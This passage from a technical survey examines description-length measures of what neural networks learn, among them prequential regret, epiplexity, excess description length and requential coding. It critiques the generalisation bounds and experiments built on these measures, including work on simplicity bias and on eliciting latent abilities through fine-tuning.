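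For example, suppose a learner memorises the random labels but ends up giving the correct label of each training image a probability of only 1/5 and every other class 4/45. The network's complexity is still about 166 kbits, because taking its most probable class for each image recovers every label. But the hindsight code takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per label, or 116 kbits in total, so the subtraction gives 50 kbits, less than a third of the network's complexity.

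The result can even be negative, which is impossible for the length of a description. This happened with three of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100. All three fitted their training labels very badly.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues give another reason. They want to measure how much a computer with limited time can learn from a dataset, and Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable because it ignores running time. The program AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. A short program could rerun that training, so the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity, even though they take up megabytes and allow superhuman play.

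Their alternative, epiplexity, starts with a two-part code. Among all programs that can compute probabilities for the data within a fixed time limit, take the one that minimises

length of the program + expected code length of the data under it.

The epiplexity of the data source is the length of that program. The second term, the expected code length, is the time-bounded entropy. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the best possible predictions. The same is true of a secure pseudorandom generator's output if the time limit is polynomial. Both are small for a string that repeats one simple pattern.

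Cellular automata can also produce data with high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models that learned rule 15 at once and made no progress on rule 30, so the data from both rules had low epiplexity. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. On its data, the loss kept falling as the models used more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

To estimate epiplexity, they train networks of several sizes on different amounts of data. Training a network with N parameters on M tokens takes about 6NM arithmetic operations, and computing its loss on further data takes about 2N per token. Within a given budget of operations, they choose the network with the shortest total code and take its estimated description length as the epiplexity.

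The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of that description length. Even if both code lengths were exact, symmetry of information would show only that a short program for the network exists, and that program might take far longer to run than the budget allows. Symmetry of information does not hold for complexity with a time limit. With rigorous code lengths, a valid two-part code would still bound only the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, not either part, since the best program may divide the total differently.

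### Which final loss to subtract

The regret uses the final model's loss on its training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* replaces this with its loss on test data, and the surplus description length of Whitney and colleagues can use the lowest loss that the type of model can reach. The table compares the results in three cases, two of them with die-rolled labels:

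| Loss subtracted for each item | Name of the difference | Random labels, uniform network | Random labels, memorised at the end | 1,000 concepts, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training loss | Prequential regret | 0 | 166 kbits | 95 bits |
| Final test loss | Excess description length | 0 | −334 kbits | 5 bits |
| Lowest achievable loss | Surplus description length | 0 | 0 | 95 bits |

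The network that memorises the labels makes confident mistakes on new images, and the table assumes that it loses 10 bits on each. Subtracting 500 kbits from a code of 166 kbits leaves −334. The regret counts everything the network stores about its training labels, whether or not it is useful elsewhere. Excess description length counts only what helps with new data, and here the training made the network worse. The two are related by

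regret / n = (test loss − training loss) + excess description length / n.

The regret therefore contains the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* guarantees a non-negative average excess description length only for population-monotonic learners, whose updates never raise their expected true loss. The memorising learner is not population-monotonic. The paper also states that the expected excess description length is always zero for random labels, but its proof relies on a network that keeps its predictions close to uniform.

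The case of the 1,000 concepts also comes from that paper. Every example belongs to one of the concepts, all equally common, and adds one extra bit to the code length if the learner has not seen its concept before. After 100 examples, the learner has seen about 95 concepts, adding about 95 extra bits. It has not seen the other 905 or so, so its test loss is 0.905 bits above the minimum. Excess description length subtracts this gap once for each of the 100 examples, which leaves about 5 bits. By 10,000 examples, all three measures are close to 1,000 bits. When there are few examples, excess description length can be far below what the network has learned, because that knowledge rarely applies to a new example.

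The paper set out to determine whether fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, teaches a language model a new ability or brings out one it already had. It treats a rise in the excess description length per example, as the number of examples grows, as a sign of teaching. If the model already had the ability, the measure should fall from the start, because a few examples are enough to show the model what to do. In the example, the measure rises until about 1,790 examples and then falls.

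One example can indeed provide many bits. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain input. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so if that is the correct label, it takes 10 bits to encode. It also identifies the rule, so the test loss drops to zero and the excess description length is 10 bits. However, the paper also claims that a label with little entropy can have high mutual information with the rule, which is impossible because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the label. If the rules really are equally likely, the answer is "yes" only once in 1,024 times, and the label provides 0.011 bits on average.

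The format of the answers can distort the measure. A model that has to write "The answer is" before every answer learns the phrase quickly, which adds a burst of excess description length unrelated to ability. The paper recommends scoring only the answer tokens.

The paper's claim that all three measures converge to the same value with unlimited data holds per item, but the totals can stay far apart. If the loss after k items exceeds the lowest achievable loss by c/√k, the code length for n items exceeds the lowest achievable total by about 2c√n bits. The final model's excess loss over n items accounts for c√n of these bits, so the excess description length is half of the total surplus at every large n.

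### A theorem about regret

Yang and colleagues tried to show which description length the regret bounds. Suppose the images X and the random seed are fixed, but the labels Y vary because the source P* is random, so training produces different weights for different labels. Let q(W|X) be the probability that training ends with the weights W. A code built from q describes the weights in −log₂ q(W|X) bits, and its average length is the entropy H(W|X).

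Their theorem has one main condition, which they call interpolation-genericity:

p_W(Y|X) ≥ q(Y|X,W).

The left side is the probability that the final network gives to its complete set of training labels. The right side is the probability that these were the training labels, given that training ended with W. If the condition holds, the theorem states that

E[regret] ≥ H(W|X) + learning cost,

where the learning cost is the extra code length due to the learner's not knowing the source. The proof has three steps:

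1. Taking logarithms in the condition shows that the hindsight code length is at most −log₂ q(Y|X,W).
2. Because the labels determine the weights, Bayes' rule gives q(Y|X,W) = P*(Y|X) / q(W|X). The hindsight code length is therefore at most −log₂ P*(Y|X) + log₂ q(W|X).
3. Subtracting this from L_preq leaves at least −log₂ q(W|X) + [L_preq + log₂ P*(Y|X)], and the average of the bracket is the learning cost.

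If the seed is also random, the mutual information I(W;Y|X) replaces H(W|X). As in the variational code, the sender gets back the bits used to make the random choices.

Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its training labels closely but many different labellings lead to the same weights. They expect it to fail if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that the weights identify the labels. They can't check the condition directly, because q has no formula for a real network.

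The condition is much stricter than this. For a given W, both sides are probabilities of labellings. Over all the labellings that lead to W, the right sides add up to exactly 1 and the left sides to at most 1. The left side can therefore be at least as large as the right for every labelling only if the two are always equal, which means the network's probabilities must match q exactly. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a match. A network also can't closely fit all the labellings that lead to it, because it can't give two different labellings a probability close to 1 each.

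A similar statement holds without the condition. Someone who has the weights and the images can't encode the labels in fewer than H(Y|X,W) bits on average, so the hindsight code length is at least that long. Call the excess over this minimum the misfit. Since the average prequential code length is H(Y|X) plus the learning cost, subtracting gives

E[regret] = I(W;Y|X) + learning cost − misfit.

The expected regret is therefore at least the description length exactly when the learning cost is at least as large as the misfit. For the cautious memorising network, the description length was 166 kbits, the learning cost about 0 and the misfit 116 kbits, which gives the regret of 50 kbits. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly has a misfit close to zero, usually far below the learning cost. Yang and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for the nearly interpolating networks they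 are interested in, even though their condition does not.

But for these networks the hindsight code length is almost zero, so the regret is nearly the whole prequential code length. The weights determine the training labels, so H(W|X) includes all the labels' entropy, and the regret doesn't separate what the network learned from what it memorised.

H(W|X) is also a poor measure of one network's complexity. If the source gives each image a single label, the images determine the labels and therefore the weights, so H(W|X) is zero however complex the network is. The average Kolmogorov complexity of the weights can exceed H(W|X) by up to the length of a description of q, which has to specify both the source and the learner. The bound L_preq + K(T) has no such gap, because it applies to the weights of the particular network.

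### What the resulting generalisation bound allows

Yang and colleagues then use the regret to bound the number of errors on test data. They start from a 2003 theorem by Blum and Langford, which considers n + m labelled images split at random into n for training and m for testing. If a network has a short description under a code fixed before the split, and makes few errors on the training images, it is unlikely to make many on the test images, because a random split would rarely put almost all of the errors in one part.

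More exactly, suppose the description takes L bits. For each possible number of test errors, calculate the probability that a random split would put at least that many of the network's errors in the test set. The bound allows every number for which this probability is at least δ × 2^(−L), and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues use

L = log₂ C(n + m, n) + (2/δ) × E[regret] + 1,

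where C(n + m, n) is the number of ways to choose the training images. They need this partition term because their code for the weights depends on which images the network trained on. The factor 2/δ comes from Markov's inequality, which turns a statement about the average description length into one about a single training run.

With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the partition term is 38,993 bits. At 95% confidence the factor is 40, so a network with a code length of 45.3 kbits that fitted its training labels almost perfectly would have a regret term of about 1.8 Mbits.

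The worst possible result is a network that gets every training image right and every test image wrong. The probability that a random split puts all 10,000 errors in the test set is 1/C(60,000, 10,000), or 2^(−38,993). The partition term and the factor δ put the threshold below this probability even without the regret. The bound therefore allows a test error of 100%.

The result is the same for any n and m, because the probability of the worst case has the same binomial coefficient in its denominator as the threshold does, and training errors only make the worst case more probable. The bound therefore does not limit test error, even with a regret of zero, because the bits needed to describe the partition are enough to describe a network that is wrong on exactly the test images.

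Yang and colleagues give a second version for training with random choices. It limits the relative entropy between the error rate on the training images and the rate on all the images. With no training errors, this relative entropy reaches only 0.263 bits when every test image is wrong. The partition term alone allows 0.78 bits (38,993 divided by 50,000), so this version does not exclude any test error rate either. Even if the partition term could be removed, the regret would have to be below about 330 bits for the bound to exclude any test error rate at 95% confidence. The correlations in Yang and colleagues' experiments do not depend on either bound.

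### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by not sending the exact training data, which a receiver who only wants a good network doesn't need. In their method, requential coding, a student network trains on data that it generates itself, and a teacher network decides which of these samples to use. Each step works like this:

1. The sender and receiver have identical copies of the student and the same random seed. They use them to define the same long list of candidate batches, all drawn from the student's own predictions.
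2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's position in the list.
4. Both parties train their copy of the student on that batch.

The receiver never needs the teacher. The sender can train it on real data in any way, without adding to the message.

The saving comes from a technique called relative entropy coding. Suppose the student considers 1,024 outcomes equally likely, while the teacher considers only 512 of them possible, again equally likely. Specifying one of the teacher's 512 outcomes takes 9 bits. But if any sample from the teacher will do, the sender can transmit the position of the first candidate that is one of the 512. Half of all candidates qualify, so this takes about 2 bits. The relative entropy KL(teacher‖student) is 1 bit, and Qiu and colleagues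 show that the average message for one batch is at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits.

The batches contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the last two terms are negligible, and the code length for the student is the sum of KL(teacher‖student) over all batches. If the teacher and student agree, encoding a step takes only a few bits, however random the data are. The length of a prequential code would include the full entropy of the batch and KL(source‖student).

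A good teacher has to be better than the student, but only slightly, because every difference between them adds bits. Qiu and colleagues start both networks from the same weights and train the teacher on real data. They smooth the teacher by averaging its recent weights. From time to time they also reset it to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it regains its previous loss, which usually leaves it closer to the student than before.

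### How small the codes are

Qiu and colleagues tested requential coding on the 100-million-parameter transformers whose prequential code was longer than their raw 32-bit weights. Storing the weights at 4 bits each, about as low as current methods can round them without much harm, takes 400 million bits. The requential code was shorter than this on all three datasets (web text as characters, web text as word pieces, and small images) and averaged less than 0.2 bits per training token. The prequential code was more than eight times as long as the requential code.

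Subtracting the hindsight code length from the prequential code also gave a figure well above the requential code. Finzi and colleagues found that, on their own datasets, the subtraction typically gave an epiplexity several times larger than requential coding did. They explain that the subtraction is roughly equivalent to requential coding with a teacher that never changes, so every step adds the student's full distance from the finished model to the code length. The two estimates usually ranked similar datasets in the same order, and requential coding takes them 2 to 10 times as long, so Finzi and colleagues recommend the subtraction for rough comparisons, particularly when a loss curve is already available.

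Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter requential codes at the same loss. As the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, the code shrank to well below one bit per parameter, which no method that stores every weight separately can achieve. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code for a given loss. Part of the reason is that decoding a larger network uses more computation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller networks might compress better if a larger one helped to encode their training data.

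They also trained models on 5 billion tokens from each of several sources. The requential code was short for uniformly random strings and repeating strings, much longer for images and longest for text. The prequential code was similar in length for random strings, images and text, because the entropy of the data accounted for most of it.

### Generalisation bounds from a valid code

A valid code for the network gives a generalisation bound directly. Qiu and colleagues use a theorem from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Let C be the code length per training token, in nats, plus a tiny term for the confidence level, and let V be the number of different tokens. With high probability, the expected loss of a slightly smoothed version of the model is at most

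training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where Σ is a non-negative number that depends on how much the losses vary. The tokens may depend on each other.

The plain prequential code is a valid code for a language model, but it is too long to give a useful bound. With C at 3.5 nats per token and a vocabulary of 50,000, the term C ln V is about 38 nats, while the loss of a uniform guess is only 10.8 nats. The subtraction gives a smaller C, but the result isn't the length of a real code, so the theorem doesn't apply.

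With prequential coding, the bound is informative. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the most compute-efficient ratio. For a model with 247 million parameters and text in an alphabet of 96 characters, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is 0.26 nats. Even if they could store the weights at 4 bits each with no loss of accuracy, C would be 0.139 nats and the bound would be at least 1.16 nats. A bound as small as 0.26 nats requires the prequential code to take less than half a bit per parameter.

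The code length per parameter fell as a power law in model size, except in the smallest models. If this continues, the bound on the generalisation gap will shrink towards zero as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* made a similar prediction from the subtraction, and the requential code gives a valid bound that supports the trend over the sizes tested.

The method also detects overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its code length grew by more than enough to offset the drop in loss. The best bound came after about one pass through the data. Storing each weight in 4 bits would have given the same model size throughout training.

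### Limits of requential coding

The code describes the student, so to measure a network already trained in the ordinary way, a researcher has to train a student to imitate it and measure the size of that approximate copy. Unlike rounding, the method can't work from the finished weights alone. It needs a complete training run with both teacher and student, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training if the researcher only wants the code length.

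The sender usually can't produce the message, because that requires searching through about 2^KL candidates for each batch. If the teacher and student differ by 0.05 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a KL of about 26,000 bits. Splitting the batch into blocks of 20 bits each would reduce the search to about a million candidates per block, but the other two terms would then lengthen each block by as much as 14 bits, or 70%. The generalisation bounds only require that a code of the reported length exists, so they don't depend on this search. Qiu and colleagues report expected lengths, and for one model with 100 million parameters they estimate that the actual length would differ by less than 1%.

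Finally, the code can only grow during training, so it also includes information that the student has since lost. If a student learned German and then forgot it while training on other text, the bits that taught it German would still be in the code. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a better code could omit those bits.

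## Does a shorter code predict better generalisation in experiments?

Prequential regret might correlate with a network's test error in practice, even though the bounds that Yang and colleagues derived from regret don't limit that error. To test this, they trained hundreds of image classifiers and compared each one's regret with its generalisation gap.

### Regret and the generalisation gap

For CIFAR-10, they trained 540 residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with connections that skip over layers. The networks had 27 designs, which combined three depths, three strengths of weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and three batch sizes. They trained each design 20 times, using four random seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. They retrained each network at up to 40 dataset sizes, from 100 images to all 15,000.

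They then correlated the regret per image with the gap for the networks with a training accuracy above 85%. They measured the gap in both log-loss and error rate. A Pearson correlation of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line. A Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

| Quantity | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, loss gap | Spearman, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
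| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Information in the weights about the training data | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Information in the activations about the inputs, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Weights and activations combined, best layer | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Regret did best in every column. The quantity in the second row, the only other one that describes the weights alone, did much worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its estimation method, which fits a normal distribution to a huge number of weights. Regret's lead is smaller when only the rankings matter, as the average information in the activations ranked the loss gaps almost as well (0.85 against 0.88), despite its low Pearson correlation.

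The correlations in the last three rows come from a 2023 study by Kawaguchi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used the same grid of settings and the same image subsets, but copied the published correlations instead of recomputing them on their own networks, which they trained in blocks. The comparison therefore mixes two sets of networks.

The CIFAR-100 experiment used 99 networks trained on all 50,000 images, and the Pearson correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. There are no baselines for this dataset because their estimates did not finish within 48 hours. Of the 99 networks, 87 were 34-layer ResNets that differed only in weight decay, dropout or random seed.

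The three networks with negative regret had training accuracies below 25%. Their gaps were small because they did badly on training and test images alike. Someone who chose a network by its gap would prefer these three to far more accurate ones. The same can happen with better networks. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.3 bits and a test loss of 0.5 bits has a smaller gap than one with losses of 0 and 0.4 bits, but the second network predicts new images better.

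### Why the correlation is partly built in

Regret and the loss gap both subtract the final training loss:

- regret per image = average prequential loss − training loss
- loss gap = test loss − training loss

Regret and the generalisation gap are both calculated by subtracting the training loss, so networks with an unusually high training loss tend to have low values of both. If the prequential, training and test losses varied independently with equal variance, the correlation between regret and gap would be 0.5, even though the prequential loss would contain no information about the test loss.

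When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the training loss subtracted in both the regret and the generalisation gap is close to zero. The regret is then nearly equal to the prequential code length, and the gap is nearly equal to the test loss. A high correlation between regret and gap among such networks means that the average loss on the prequential blocks predicts the test loss.

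This is not surprising, because both are losses on images that the network hasn't trained on. With 40 sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the last block has about 1,800 images, or 12% of the data. The network that encodes its labels has trained on the other 88% for the full 200 epochs, so its loss on that block is almost the same measurement as the test loss. Networks trained on more than half of the images encode nearly half of the labels.

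Yang and colleagues present regret as a measure that needs no held-out data. They don't set any images aside permanently, but each block is held out until the learner trains on it. An obvious alternative is therefore an ordinary validation loss, which takes one extra training run on, say, 90% of the images. On their CIFAR-10 schedule, a prequential run takes about six times as many training steps as training the final network once. They don't report how well a validation loss predicts the gap, or how well the prequential code length predicts the test loss without the subtraction.

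In the experiments, networks that do better early in the learning curve usually also do better at the end, at least among ResNets with different depths and regularisation. These networks have similar built-in assumptions about images, so their learning curves may rarely cross. The comparison would be harder with networks of different types.

### Rankings across different architectures

Bornschein and colleagues provide that comparison. For each architecture, they searched for the settings with the shortest prequential code and measured the final network's test error. They also ran the same search with ordinary training on the full dataset. These are their results for ImageNet, with code lengths and losses converted to bits:

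| Network | Code for the labels | Test error after the prequential run | Test error after ordinary training | Test loss after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2.84 Mbits | 28.2% | 26.6% | 1.59 bits |
| ResNet-50 | 3.19 Mbits | 29.1% | 28.7% | 1.66 bits |
| ResNet-34 | 3.39 Mbits | 30.9% | 29.9% | 1.80 bits |
| VGG-type network | 3.68 Mbits | 36.8% | – | – |
| DeiT-S | 3.94 Mbits | 31.7% | 28.1% | 1.76 bits |

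The three ResNets rank in the same order in every column. The deepest one predicted better from the start of the sequence, so any crossings between its curve and the others did not affect the ranking. On CIFAR-100, narrower versions of the VGG-type network also did worse throughout, even when there was little data. In both cases, the network with the shortest code also generalised best.

DeiT-S is an exception. It had the longest code of the five networks, but after ordinary training it made fewer errors than ResNet-50 and ResNet-34, whose codes were 19% and 14% shorter. DeiT-S is a transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network and usually needs more data to learn the same things. Crossing learning curves, like those of learners A and B, would produce this result.

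Crossing curves explain only part of the difference, and the training method also contributes. After the prequential run, DeiT-S made more errors than all three ResNets. Every network with results from both methods did better on ImageNet with ordinary training, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, and DeiT-S gained the most. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that continued training from old weights contributes to this gap too. A code length from such a run measures the continually trained learner, which may not be the one someone intends to use.

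The code length also reflects a learner's average performance over its whole history, which can be very different from its final performance. The best VGG-type network on CIFAR-10 made 6,600 mistakes while encoding the 50,000 labels, an error rate of 13%, but its final test error was 5.8%.

### Accuracy and log-loss

Even without early losses, a code length could rank classifiers differently from their error rates, because it is a sum of log-losses. Suppose two classifiers make the same mistakes on images with ten classes, and are right on 90% of them. One always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.99, and both spread the rest evenly over the other classes. The code length is 0.79 bits per label for the first and 0.99 for the second, about a quarter more.

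On ImageNet, DeiT-S made fewer errors than ResNet-50 after ordinary training (28.1% against 28.7%), but its test loss was higher. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-type network had a shorter code than a wide ResNet (31.9 kbits against 33.0) and a lower test error (5.8% against 7.4%), but a slightly higher test loss. After ordinary training, the wide ResNet had the lower error instead, by 0.2 points.

The log-loss is more useful than the error rate to someone who needs reliable probabilities. But if only the top prediction matters, a shorter code may just reflect better calibration.

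### Training speed as a selection criterion

Before these experiments, Lyle and colleagues had argued in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) that models that train faster have a higher marginal likelihood, the Bayesian counterpart of the prequential code length, and so a shorter code. They define training speed as the number of items a model needs before it predicts accurately.

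In the experiments, the marginal likelihood is estimated during training from parameters sampled from the posterior. The exact loss on the next item is the negative logarithm of its probability averaged over the posterior, and a single sample gives a loss that is too high on average. Suppose two parameter settings are equally likely and give the next item probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit, but the separate losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. Averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm brings the estimate closer to the true value.

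In 2021, Ru and colleagues applied the idea to neural architecture search, in which a program compares many candidate network designs. If early training losses were enough to rank the candidates, the program wouldn't have to train them all to the end. Networks in this setting usually make several passes over the data, and a sum of losses that includes the later passes is no longer a code length.

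Lotfi and colleagues showed that models which train faster don't always have a higher marginal likelihood. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same objection to Ru and colleagues, and attributes the mismatch to the weight of the first few losses. Suppose model C loses 10 bits on the first item and 0.01 on every later one, while model D loses 0.5 bits on each of the first ten items and 0.01 after that. C learns the task after one item and D after ten, and from then on they predict equally well, but D's total code is about 5 bits shorter.

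The disagreement is partly about what "faster" means. If it means a smaller area under the curve, the claim is true by definition. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) draws a weaker conclusion from this definition, that the faster model reaches some level of accuracy in fewer steps. This is correct if the losses never rise, but that level may not be the one that matters. At 300 items, learner A has the shorter code. Its loss falls to 0.5 bits after 4 items, compared with 25 for learner B, but only B reaches 0.15 bits, after 200 items.

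*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* also gives an argument on the other side. PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound the test loss of predictors drawn from a distribution, imply that a high marginal likelihood guarantees good predictions on new data, provided that the Bayesian inference is done correctly. Similarly, a learner that averages 0.9 bits per label should end with a loss of at most 0.9, if its expected loss never rises. But this is only an upper bound, and a rival that averages 1.2 bits could end at 0.3. A short code is therefore good evidence that a learner predicts well, but a long code is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Lotfi and colleagues accept the PAC-Bayes connection but deny that it justifies choosing between models by marginal likelihood.

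### Evidence that the ranking can reverse

The most direct counter-evidence also comes from Lotfi and colleagues, who found that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation among trained neural networks. When it is, choosing the network with the highest marginal likelihood would be worse than choosing at random.

For networks of that size, nobody can compute the marginal likelihood exactly. Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which finds one good setting of the weights and fits a bell curve around it. They illustrate how this can fail using a model with one parameter w that predicts values scattered around sin(w). Because the sine repeats, a prior that allows a wider range of w includes more equally good solutions, and the true marginal likelihood hardly changes. The Laplace estimate keeps falling as the prior widens because it includes only one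 solution. The approximation also penalises networks for having many parameters, even when the functions they compute are simple.

A prequential code doesn't use this approximation, so the negative correlation isn't direct evidence against code lengths computed by training networks. But the other cause that Lotfi and colleagues identify does apply, because a learner with a very wide prior can predict poorly at first, which makes its code long, and still generalise well.

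They also show that overfitting can produce a high marginal likelihood. They used a small neural network as the average function of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives probabilities to functions. When they adjusted the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood, the model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. The adjusted weights were part of the prior, so the marginal likelihood did not penalise them. In terms of codes, they had moved information about the data into the learner without counting its bits in K(T).

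Tuning a learner to shorten its prequential code risks fitting chance features of the dataset. Adjusting thousands of continuous values to the same dataset can shorten the code by luck far more than picking the best of a few hundred settings can, and the resulting code length is then no longer a fair test of generalisation.

### When networks drop simple features for complex ones

Codes can help to predict what a network will learn, as well as summarise its performance. Networks often learn simple patterns rather than complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. For instance, a classifier of water birds and land birds may rely on whether the background contains water. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats this as a choice between rules, in which the network learns the rule that gives the shortest two-part code for its training labels.

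Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe and then needs ℓ bits per label. The total for N labels is

L + N × ℓ,

which is a straight line when plotted against N. A simple rule starts lower, and a more accurate one rises more slowly. Rule 2 takes over from rule 1 when

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

To test this, the researchers used images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was 5 or more. Each image belonged to one of two environments, and the digit's colour depended on its label, with the colours swapped between environments. In some experiments, the last column of pixels also held a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a set specific to the image's environment. A model can use the watermark to identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour.

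In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no watermarks. In the second, the environments were equally common, 15% of the labels were wrong for the digit, and each environment had 50 watermarks. The lowest possible loss for each rule follows from these proportions:

| Rule | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.81 bits per label | 1 bit per label |
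| Shape of the digit | 0 | 0.61 |
| Colour and watermark together | – | 0 |

If the rule for digit shapes took 500 bits more to describe than the rule for colour, a network in the first experiment should switch from colour to shapes at about 500/0.81 ≈ 620 images. In the second experiment, a network should rely on shapes at moderate training-set sizes, then switch to colour and watermark once it has enough images to justify memorising 100 patterns.

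The researchers estimated the switching point without looking at the networks it was supposed to describe:

1. For each rule, they made a dataset in which only the relevant feature was informative and shuffled everything else.
2. They trained new networks on increasing amounts of this data. The area between the loss curve and its final level gave the rule's description length.
3. They measured the same networks' loss on the original data, which gave the bits per label.
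4. They also included networks from earlier points on the curve, which know the feature only roughly, and calculated which rule had the shortest total code at each dataset size.

They then trained ordinary networks on the original data. To find which feature each network used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. They repeated the comparison while varying the label noise, the balance between the environments, and the number of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. Networks switched away from digit shapes later when there were more watermarks, and switched to shapes earlier when colour was less reliable, as the formula implies.

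The match is close, but the networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts. Around a switching point, they used both features at once, whereas the theory compares rules that each use only one. The test involved only one artificial task and small networks with two hidden layers. The description lengths come from subtracting a final loss, so they are estimates and not the lengths of real codes. In practice, they measure how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature on its own. The experiment shows that this speed predicts which feature the networks use when several are available.

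### Distribution shift

In the second digit experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. Networks trained on a moderate number of images depended most on the shape of the digit, which works in any environment. With enough data, networks relied on colour and watermark instead. This gave a lower loss on images from the same two environments, and a shorter code for each additional label. In a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, these networks would have no way to tell what the colours mean.

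*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* concludes that there can be a range of dataset sizes in which a network is most robust. With less data, the network relies on easy shortcuts such as the background of a photograph, and with more data it can use complex cues that are specific to the training environments. The researchers suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes act as regularisation.

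A code length can't reveal this problem because it includes only losses on the training sequence. A cue that works throughout that sequence shortens the code whether or not it works on other data.

### Few bits or many in fine-tuning

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* also suggests that a pretrained network can adopt complex rules with less data, because it has already learned part of them and so needs fewer bits to describe them. Fine-tuning experiments on language models test a similar idea. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* predicted that bringing out an ability a model already has would take far less information, measured as excess description length, than teaching a new one.

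*Bits That Count*, the companion paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, reports that teaching a model a new ability took orders of magnitude more information than bringing out an existing one to a comparable level. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance. The pattern held across several model families and sizes, on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments indicated that a model's prior knowledge of the task causes the difference.

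An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited the information fine-tuning could add in another way, by training only a few of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gained from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, so training them could not have added much knowledge. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

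Excess description length can't predict how well a model will generalise, because its formula already contains the test loss. The theorem that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* calls a generalisation bound is an identity that follows directly from the definition. The fine-tuning results are therefore evidence about where an ability came from, but provide little evidence about whether the learner with the shorter code will generalise better.

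*Bits That Count* estimates how much predictive information a given number of trainable parameters can absorb from the data. It uses this limit to predict when LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, will do worse than fine-tuning all the weights.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* also notes that a higher learning rate can produce a better final model but a longer code, because the early predictions are worse. A comparison of two tasks or models should therefore use the same training procedure, or the difference in bits may come from the procedure.
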